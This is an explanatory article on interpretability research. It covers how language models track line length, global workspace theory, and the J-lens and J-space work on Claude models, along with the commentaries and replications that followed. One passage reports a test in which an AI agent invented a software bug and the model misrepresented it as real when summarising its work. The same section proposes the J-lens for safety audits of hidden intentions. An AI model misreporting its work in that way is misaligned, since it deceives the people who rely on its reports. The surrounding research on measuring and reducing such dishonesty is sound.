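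In its later layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, a diagonal separates the words that fit from those that don't. A flat boundary of this kind in the model's activations predicted real line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

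### Interventions and an illusion

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the codes. When they ablated the dimensions that carry the character count, the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line, even if they changed only the six main dimensions. Both experiments also worked on the code for characters remaining.

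Makelov and colleagues had shown that a successful patch can mislead, but here the researchers had other evidence. They could see the rotation in the heads' weights, and they used their account of the mechanism to find a way to make it fail. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section in lists of code edits. When the researchers put "@@" into the sentence about aluminium, those heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

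Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect on the prediction, and the few that severely disrupted it mostly came from computer code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more. They call this a "visual illusion", but don't claim that human illusions work the same way.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the code in other companies' models. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models had similar curves, although the signal peaked in later layers than in Claude. The Llama and Gemma models examined more closely also had directions that responded to a limited range of positions. GPT-2's code was much weaker, and even its largest version predicted only 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the difference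 depends more on training text than on size. The study shows that the code is common, but it included no interventions to test whether these models use it in the same way.

### Did the comparison with place cells help?

The place-cell comparison describes the features well, but it doesn't seem to have led anyone to them. Gurnee and colleagues say they first tried probing and patching but made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked or where. They made progress by tracing which learned directions had contributed to one predicted line break. These included directions for the lengths of the previous and current lines. Several were often active at once, which made the researchers suspect a continuous curve.

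Knowing about place cells may have helped the researchers recognise the pattern, since Gurnee had suggested such cells as an inspiration in 2023. But they don't mention this in their account of the discovery, and they report no experiment that depended on knowing about place cells. They could, for instance, have tested whether the character-count features rearrange from one kind of document to another, as place cells often change their preferred locations when an animal enters a new room.

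They also offer a simpler explanation for the shape of the code. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere and made each point attract its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repel all the others. The points settled into the same kind of rippled curve. Any system that has to keep many ordered values distinct in a few dimensions might therefore arrive at a similar code, whether the values are a rat's positions on a track or character positions in a line of text.

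## Global workspace theory and the search for a workspace in language models, 1988 to July 2026

A language model that breaks its lines in the right places keeps a count of characters, but it may not be able to state the count or calculate with it. People also can describe almost none of the processing their brains do to control posture and parse grammar. Global workspace theory tries to explain what is special about the small part of the brain's processing that people can describe, hold in mind and reason with. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models contain a similar division.

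### The theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He described the mind as a collection of specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel, with none in charge. They compete or cooperate for access to a shared store, the global workspace, from which a processor can broadcast its message to the rest. Baars compared the workspace to a classroom blackboard and a television station (passages reprinted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes*, 2009). The workspace has a small capacity, and according to a summary by the neuroscientist Dehaene (2026), only one coalition of processors can send its output there at a time.

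Brain science borrowed the idea of a global workspace from artificial intelligence, where researchers now look for such a workspace in neural networks. Baars (2002), in *The conscious access hypothesis*, credits Allen Newell and his co-workers with first showing that specialised programs could use a workspace to solve problems together that none could solve alone. Newell's group did not connect the idea with consciousness.

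Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed that the brain might implement a global workspace through neurons with long axons, scattered across the cortex, that connect its specialised areas. In their model, only one pattern can be active among these neurons at a time. It takes over suddenly and suppresses the others.

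They tested the idea in a small simulated network on the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in green ink and must name the ink colour. The network could name a colour or read a word through direct connections, without the workspace. When it had to name the ink colour of a conflicting word, it at first kept reading the word. Its errors triggered workspace activity, which varied for about 30 trials before settling into a pattern that strengthened the colour signal and suppressed the word.

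Experiments show how much the brain can do without awareness. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) describes one in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each number appeared, the researchers flashed another number too briefly for anyone to see. People answered faster the closer the hidden number was to the visible one, and recordings showed that the brain had begun to prepare a hand movement in response to the hidden number. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is needed for other things, such as holding information over time and combining operations in new ways.

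Information enters the workspace through ignition. According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, neurons in the visual cortex must first represent the information strongly enough and for long enough to reach a wider network. Bottom-up signals and top-down attention must then "ignite" self-sustaining activity across the brain.

Global workspace theory makes claims about function, such as the flexible use and broadcast of information, and about mechanism, such as self-sustaining loops. A network could perform these functions without having these mechanisms.

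### Networks with a workspace built in

The 1998 network had a workspace because its designers built one in, and later networks were also designed with one. In 2021 Anirudh Goyal and colleagues built networks whose modules communicated through a shared memory with only a few slots. The modules competed to write to the memory, and all of them could then read the result. On several tasks, this worked better than direct communication between modules. In the same year Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed connecting separately trained networks, such as one for images and one for language, through a shared space that translates between their codes. These projects suggest that a workspace can be useful to a network, but they can't show whether a network would develop one through training alone.

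In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned several theories of consciousness into 14 "indicator properties" to look for in AI systems. Four come from global workspace theory:

- specialised modules that can work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, so that something has to select its contents
- broadcast of those contents to all modules
- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that it can consult modules one after another

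They doubted that a transformer's residual stream qualifies as the workspace, because it is as wide as the inputs and outputs of the layers that use it and so isn't a bottleneck. But a small part of what the stream carries might play a special role.

### The J-lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a global workspace in models that nobody had designed to have one. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the paper. In one, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the paper had changed partly in response to their questions.

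People can usually put conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that dispose a model to say a certain word, now or later.

Suppose we change one number in the residual stream slightly, at one layer and one token. The final layer's stream then changes too, at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. But a Jacobian from a single text mixes a general disposition to say a word with whatever the model happens to be using the concept for. In this invented example, we increase the activation along one direction and measure the effect on the scores of two words:

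| Text | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A riddle about legs | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A story set in a cellar | 0.9 | 0 |
| A guide to garden animals | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a thousand texts, few of which would ask about legs, the average for "eight" would be close to zero, while the average for "spider" would stay high. The J-lens therefore uses the averaged Jacobian for each layer:

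J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the stream at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps:

scores = U · norm(J h)

where norm rescales the vector and U is the unembedding. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Each row of U J is a J-lens vector, the direction associated with one token.

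An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the unembedding directly, as if every layer used the same code as the final one. Suppose the final layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and "web" as (0, 1), but a middle layer represents "spider" as (0, 1), and later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens would read the middle layer as "web", while the J-lens would read it as "spider" because J includes the swap.

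The J-lens and the logit lens agree in a model's last layers but differ in earlier ones. On a question about the colour of Mars, the J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" over successive layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but meaningless fragments before that. A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. Its top word was "red" from a little over a third of the way through the layers, so it skipped "Mars". Of the three methods, it predicted the next token best but was the worst at revealing the intermediate steps.

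### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few vectors can produce without any negative amounts:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

They usually set k, the number of vectors allowed, at 25 or less. The method is much like the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field used on photographs, but with a ready-made dictionary.

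Suppose a stream has two dimensions and three J-lens vectors, pointing at 0°, 60° and 120°. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, and most of the plane lies outside it. The nearest point in the J-space to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The J-space part makes up 90% of the activation's squared length here, but in the real models it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

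Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists five properties that the paper attributes to the J-space. A model can report what is in the J-space, change it on request, reason with it and use its contents for many tasks, but doesn't need it for routine processing. Only the first property, that a model can report the contents, follows in part from how the researchers found the J-space.

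### Reporting a thought

In one test of the first property, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the model gave it as the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the Soccer and Rugby vectors the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. With the amounts swapped, the model answered "Rugby".

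Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected such a link, since the J-lens selects vectors by their effect on the model's words. A second experiment shows that the vectors do more than make the model say a word. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" vector while the model was reading the question, it reported lightning only at the point in its answer where it named the thought. The same happened on most trials with other concepts.

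They also tested whether other parts of a concept's representation would work equally well. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size:

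| What they swapped | Replacement among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

When they also prevented later layers from moving the concept back into the J-space, the 5% fell to zero. This is a large difference for such a small part of the representation. However, the task was to say the concept's name, and the J-space part consists of vectors chosen for their effect on words, so the comparison probably favoured that part.

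### Holding something in mind

To test control, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same point went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". The copied sentence contained no trace of either task.

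These words almost never appeared in the J-space when the prompt didn't mention the topic, but mentioning it without any instruction had nearly as much effect as asking the model to concentrate on it. Much of the apparent control may therefore be priming. When the model was told not to think about the topic, the words appeared about as often as after a bare mention, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to people's difficulty in not thinking of a white bear. Telling the model that the topic was irrelevant gave better evidence of control, because the words then appeared much less often than after a bare mention.

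Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. The researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and gave it similar instructions about tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instructions raised the J-lens readings for matching words, such as "python", by several standard deviations. A probe for the same property outside the J-space moved by about one standard deviation or less. Real examples, such as Python code, moved that probe by three to six standard deviations.

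### Reasoning in steps

The J-lens could also detect steps in the model's reasoning that don't appear in its answer. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another case, the model was about to complete a couplet with "coming fight". After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

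Across 50 questions with one hidden step, swapping that step changed the top answer as expected 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps might work because the "spider" vector already contains a little of "eight". But swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the step before it has the answer.

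The researchers then represented the hidden steps without the J-lens, by averaging activations from different prompts that implied the same concept. The J-space part of these representations held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. That second figure fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space content fixed. This is stronger evidence than the sport test, because the model never outputs the word that the researchers swap.

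An arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, shows what the later steps do with a swapped number. In Sonnet 4.5 the researchers found 21, 42 and 49 in the J-space, along with "doubled". These swaps made the new answer the model's top prediction:

| Swap | New answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 → 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The number 63 led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the model was calculating with it and not just repeating it. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

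### One edit, many questions

If the J-space broadcasts its contents, a single edit should change the answers to many questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers about the capital, language and continent became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps, using four questions each about countries, months, animals and numbers. Only 76 swaps (40%) made the expected answer the model's top answer, rising to 101 when the strength of the swap was doubled. At normal strength, swaps worked best for countries, succeeding in 42 of 48 cases, and failed in all 48 cases for numbers.

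Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match. Either way, the evidence for broadcast is good for countries but inconsistent for the other categories.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

To test selectivity, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

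The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have picked up Spanish from the passage when continuing it. A second test, based on the line-breaking task, avoided this problem by applying the swap at every position. The swap turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of the number, it answered S instead of F. But it still broke lines in the same place. Numbers appeared in the J-space only when the question required them, so the model seems able to bring a count into the J-space that it otherwise keeps elsewhere.

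The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors across a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to say. At most positions in ordinary text, this changed the model's next-token prediction relatively little. The strongest version divided the other tasks into two groups:

| Little or no effect | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
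|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Multi-step reasoning |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

Accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The model did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read them back from the text.

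Gurnee and colleagues interpret the division as automatic versus flexible processing. But a trivia question often requires recalling only one fact, and elsewhere they class one-step recall as automatic. The division could equally be between tasks in which the model chooses or copies an answer and tasks in which it has to produce one. Removing vectors that promote words might well damage the second kind more, even though the ablation spared the words the model was about to produce.

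They also suggest that one could define "automatic" in a language model as whatever doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim about automatic tasks true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

The ablation also changed how models described experience. With part of the J-space removed, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own "stream of consciousness", but in a more mechanical tone. Its descriptions of an imagined person's feelings changed in the same way, so the effect isn't specific to what a model says about itself.

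### Layers and capacity

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Before about layer 38, the J-lens readouts make little sense. From there to about layer 92, they carry abstract content that often persists from one token to the next, and in the last layers they match the word the model is about to produce. The researchers call these stages "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". The early readouts may make little sense because of the lens itself, since an averaged Jacobian might fail to read layers so far from the output.

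In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical token, more than random directions would explain, though they don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and just one or two in a single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The J-space seems to have represented the category through its members. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few items.

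The J-space is less exclusive than the workspace Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux described, in which only one pattern can be active at a time. Two topics that the model had to retain appeared together at about the rate expected by chance. But when either a topic or the answer to a calculation was present at a token, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Calculation may therefore compete for space in a way that holding a topic does not.

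### A test for ignition

If models have something like ignition, an ambiguous input should settle suddenly on one interpretation. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

input = (1 − α)B + αA

They then measured how far each layer's activation lay along the line from pure B to pure A. In the early layers this roughly followed α, so a mixture with 30% of A lay about 30% of the way along. From around layer 38, the activation stayed close to one end, then switched abruptly to the other when α crossed a threshold. For the most ambiguous mixtures, individual sentences fell on one side or the other, with few in between.

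This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it provides independent evidence that something changes at that depth. But activity outside the J-space became nearly as all-or-none, only slightly later. Training also uses only whole tokens, and the model may push a mixture towards the nearest familiar word for reasons unrelated to a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect mirrors ignition in the brain, where the active state also has to sustain itself.

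### Connections to the rest of the network

A workspace should also have unusually wide connections. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplified the output directions of single MLP units no more strongly than random directions.

Part of this may result from the method itself. The J-lens finds its vectors by tracing effects through all the later layers, including the next MLP, so it will tend to favour directions that MLP responds to. MLP units in the layer before also had stronger connections to J-lens vectors than to random directions, and the same objection doesn't apply there because earlier layers play no direct part in the calculation.

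Some attention heads seem to carry J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers ablated the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, the model's reports of planted thoughts fell from 54% of trials to 9%. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce the reports. Ablating the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

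### What training adds

The J-space already exists in a model trained only to predict text, and later training as an assistant changes its contents. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says the pain has gone. While the assistant model is still processing this message, its J-space contains "dangerous" and "WARNING", whereas the earlier version's contains words such as "pain" and "now".

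Gurnee and colleagues also made a new prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when not asked. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, added a request to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and the model had to summarise the work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the invention and 1 means presenting the bug as real.

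Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same ablation left the original model at 0.25. On a second test of deception, ablation reversed only part of the improvement. Training on so much text about honesty could make a model more honest for many reasons, but the first ablation suggests that most of the effect on that test depended on the J-space. The prediction comes from a narrower idea than global workspace theory, namely that models reason with concepts they can put into words.

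The researchers also suggest using the J-lens in safety audits, to look for judgements and intentions that a model doesn't write down.

### The limits the researchers describe

Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens as an incomplete way to find a model's workspace. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". They built an extension for longer words, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. A readout is also only a list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. The researchers can make no sense of some readouts.

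They don't claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes. They did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processors, the first of Butlin's four indicators. A transformer also has no loops within a single pass through its layers, though its depth can stand in for a limited number of repeated steps, and the model can continue for longer by writing text and reading it back. Human working memory fades within seconds, whereas attention lets a model retrieve what it computed at much earlier tokens.

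The paper concerns access consciousness, which means that information is available for report, reasoning and action. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Philosophers disagree about how access consciousness relates to subjective experience.

The researchers also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. In their experiments, the same character count entered it for one question but not for another, which suggests some form of selection. Baars's theory attributes selection to competition between processors, but nobody had identified a corresponding mechanism in the models by July 2026.

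## Is it a global workspace? The dispute and the tests since July 2026

The claim that a language model has a global workspace is about function. It means that the model selects some of its information and makes it available for report, reasoning and many other uses. Whether the model has subjective experience is a separate question, which none of the studies so far has settled. Anthropic invited three outside commentaries on the July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). By November, several other researchers had tested parts of the claim or built tools for doing so.

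### Does the brain theory fit?

Dehaene and Naccache argue that the J-space largely qualifies as a global workspace. They helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, so they have a stake in it, but they also know what a workspace has to explain in people. They say a workspace in a machine must make information available throughout the system and let the system monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. For example, "damn" and other words for failure appeared in the J-space after a model was told to suppress a thought and failed.

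They are most struck that nobody built the J-space in. A transformer's design doesn't separate a workspace from the rest of the network, and the training goal doesn't require one. They suggest that brains and networks may both develop a workspace when they have to reason in steps and reuse intermediate results. The J-space is not a product of its training target in the way that the early grid cells were, though the way it was measured may still have shaped it.

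They also noticed that J-space activations are "spiky": mostly small, with occasional very large values. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, which is how they think human thought works. But any code made of rarely active features would also be spiky, so this is weak evidence.

Their list of differences is just as specific:

| | Workspace in the brain, according to the theory | J-space |
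|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sudden, competitive and self-sustaining | Partly shown |
| Capacity | Very small; working memory holds three or four items | About 25 active vectors, but probably far fewer separate ideas |
| Physical basis | Neurons with long axons | Directions across units that also carry other information |
| Persistence | Signals loop between brain areas | No loops within one pass through the layers |

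Dehaene and Naccache think the physical basis hardly matters to whether a machine can do the same job. The missing loops are harder to dismiss. The brain's workspace stays active without any input, and its spontaneous patterns break down under anaesthesia, whereas a transformer computes only when it has text to process. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they suggest that the network's depth and the text it writes and reads back partly substitute for loops. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, accepts the J-space as a working example of a global workspace. But it also cautions that the finding concerns a single pass, so it doesn't establish the recurrence that several theories require.

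Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that the paper had not shown ignition, meaning sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiment in which they mixed two countries and the later layers settled on one. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge this result in their commentary but keep the heading "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated".

### Experiments borrowed from consciousness research

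Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a person has to do the opposite of what comes automatically, on the theory that this takes conscious control. In Anthropic's version, the model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, one passage described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country or a different one.

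The researchers ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, here France. Ablating it in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. After ablation in the early workspace layers, the model could still name France almost as well, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often.

Removing the early vector made the model say "France" more often, so the early representation seems to help the model hold an answer back. If the vector only pushed the model towards saying "France", removing it should have made the word easier to avoid. A fivefold rise can still be small in absolute terms if failures were rare to begin with.

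Another test is based on conditioning. Animals can learn to link two overlapping signals without awareness, but according to the theory, a gap of a second or two between the signals makes awareness necessary. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for language models that uses sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, "river" always comes last if "violin" came first, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's completions at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. But longer gaps may simply be harder, in which case many other kinds of damage would also impair those completions first.

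### A set, a stream or a workspace?

The second commentary, by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, comes from researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning (a "privileged set").
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and what it affects.
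- The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that receive its contents.

They find strong evidence for the privileged set but only suggestive evidence for a stream. Some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two kinds might hardly affect each other. The J-lens would find both, since both make certain words more likely later on. The model would then seem to have one workspace when it really had several unrelated mechanisms.

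The multi-step arithmetic is some evidence for a stream, because each number in the J-space shapes the next. The attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content from one token to another are also some evidence, but their scores are averages, so a head might copy only a fragment of the J-space, or copy it inaccurately. A shared entry mechanism is much of what would make the J-space a stream, and nobody has yet worked out how information gets into it.

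Butlin and his co-authors also doubt that the J-space has quite the right boundaries. A model's vocabulary may have separate tokens for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", which express one concept, and no single token for "sheepdog". If the model has a true workspace made of concepts, the J-space only approximates it. Counting active J-lens vectors could then overstate or understate the workspace's capacity.

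The third claim has the least support. A language model may consist of many overlapping circuits of different sizes, and it isn't clear what broadcasting to "every module" would then mean. Still, the four don't object to Anthropic's use of the term "global workspace", and they note that the modular picture of the brain is also contested.

*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) turns some of these requirements into measurable quantities. A system's specialised parts must be able to influence the candidate workspace and be influenced by it. The same internal patterns must carry influence in both directions and support many different routes from one part to another. In simulated systems, these criteria excluded hubs that worked in only one direction and bottlenecks that carried too few distinct signals. This kind of test would suit the J-space well, because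 the J-lens selects vectors only by their effects on later layers, not by what can write to them.

### Would a plainer theory do?

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary in the collection. He finds strong evidence for a working memory but takes no position on whether it amounts to a global workspace.

Nanda's reasoning doesn't need neuroscience. A model that solves a problem in several steps during one pass has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream connects its layers. If many circuits produce or use the same concept, it helps if they all use the same direction for it, much as programmers agree on a format for passing data. On this view, the J-lens works because many of those concepts are also things the model might say.

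Nanda also considered whether the apparent steps could be an illusion. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capital cities and get "Paris" in one step, without ever working out "France". Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because the "France" vector contains some of the general direction for French things. He thinks this is unlikely, mainly because in the Claude models swaps of the hidden step worked in earlier layers than swaps of the answer.

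Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who studies theories of consciousness, is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he starts by noting that the J-lens measures how far an activation disposes a model to say a word. Older accounts of a global workspace also required modules and signals that loop back, which would rule out language models from the start. Hoel argues that without those requirements, little remains except reportability, so researchers who select representations for being reportable will find them reportable whatever the model is like.

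Hoel thinks most of the other properties have similarly dull explanations. The apparent ignition could just be the model settling on one reading of an ambiguous input. The apparent broadcast could mean only that later layers tend to use information that strongly affects the output. He also points out that, by the paper's own account, much of the same structure can be recovered with the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model is about to output.

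The objection is sound for the experiments on report, as Gurnee and colleagues largely accept, but it is weaker for silent reasoning. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning, and the paper gives examples. The model kept breaking lines correctly after the researchers changed the character count in its J-space. In the arithmetic problem, the first addition also seemed to happen outside the J-space. The J-lens could therefore have found vectors that affected the model's words but had no part in its reasoning. But changing a step that the model never wrote down often changed the answer in the predicted way. The avoidance experiment is further evidence against the objection, because the vector for a word helped the model avoid saying it.

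This answers the charge that the finding was inevitable, but it doesn't show that explaining the finding requires a theory of the brain. Nanda's working-memory account predicts the silent reasoning just as well, and probably the avoidance result too, because a model has to represent a word in some form to avoid it. The clear contribution of global workspace theory has been to suggest experiments. It gave Lindsey's team a reason to look for reportable representations, and the avoidance task came from the study of conscious control.

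Ostrow, Qian and Toni J.B. (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out that the J-lens favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant from one token position to the next, and has consistent effects in different contexts. They checked the theory on a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with hidden states. When they changed the task in ways that made its features more or less coherent, the J-lens responded as predicted.

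Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether there is a workspace, but they say that these preferences explain earlier results with the J-lens. A direction whose effects grow through the layers and hold across contexts will look influential and long-lasting. Some of the evidence for broadcasting may therefore reflect how the J-lens selects its vectors. The representations may still matter to the model, but a fair test has to compare them with other directions that are equally influential.

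### Do other models have the same structure?

Gurnee and colleagues divided the layers into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" stages. Hoel replies that if the J-space is a workspace, the layers nearest the output should belong to it too, because the J-lens works best there. Gurnee and colleagues exclude those layers because the J-space there mostly contains the next word, and they describe their choice of where to draw the line as "somewhat post-hoc".

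Hoel does accept that one piece of evidence for the stages isn't built into the measure. The researchers calculate a separate set of J-lens vectors for each layer, so nothing forces neighbouring layers to arrange words in the same way. They compare two layers using CKA (centred kernel alignment), which takes the similarity of every pair of word vectors within each layer and scores how well the two patterns agree. If "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "tax" in both layers, that raises the score. If the stages are sharp, two layers might score 0.9 within a stage and 0.3 across a boundary, whereas with gradual change the score would fall a little with each layer of distance.

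Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed three clear blocks, but the paper says that in some other models the change is more gradual and the blocks contain smaller ones. It also says that skipping layers made the changes between blocks look sharper than they were. If a plot includes only every fourth layer, a change spread over four layers looks like a single jump.

Hoel then cites an analysis of open models, done by someone at Prime Intellect using Anthropic's published code, that shows no sharp three-part structure. Many of these models can do multi-step reasoning, so if the result holds, such reasoning can't require a sharply bounded workspace. Hoel presents the analysis as early work by someone else and doesn't want to rely on it heavily. It also isn't an exact replication, because Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for one. No study published since seems to have settled the point.

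Separate work on open models has tested different parts of the claim, with results more favorable to Anthropic. Nanda and two students, working from an advance draft of the paper, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts instead of the original 1,000, and reproduced several of the experiments. But on some of their prompts, swapping the hidden step worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the evidence against the "Frenchness" explanation is less clear in that model.

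Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared J-lens vectors for 1,456 words across 23 language models from five families. For models from different families, the average CKA rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers. It was only 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Much of the agreement comes from the output vocabulary, since the unembedding vectors alone gave a CKA of 0.64.

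They also found that a rotation fitted on some words could map the vectors for other words from one model to another. In one test, they took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's representation of a dog photograph. The vision-language model then identified an elephant in the photograph. The word directions are therefore not unique to Claude, but these results are not evidence of three stages. The average agreement rises steadily with depth, and averaging over so many pairs of models would smooth out any jumps.

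### Selecting what to look at

The most direct test of selection in open models is *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), which extended the J-lens to models that answer questions about images. Huang and Wang chose three objects in each of 100 photographs and wrote a question for each object that identified it without naming it. Just before the model answered, they checked whether the requested object's name ranked above the other two in the readout. They counted a photograph as a success at a given layer only if this worked for all three questions.

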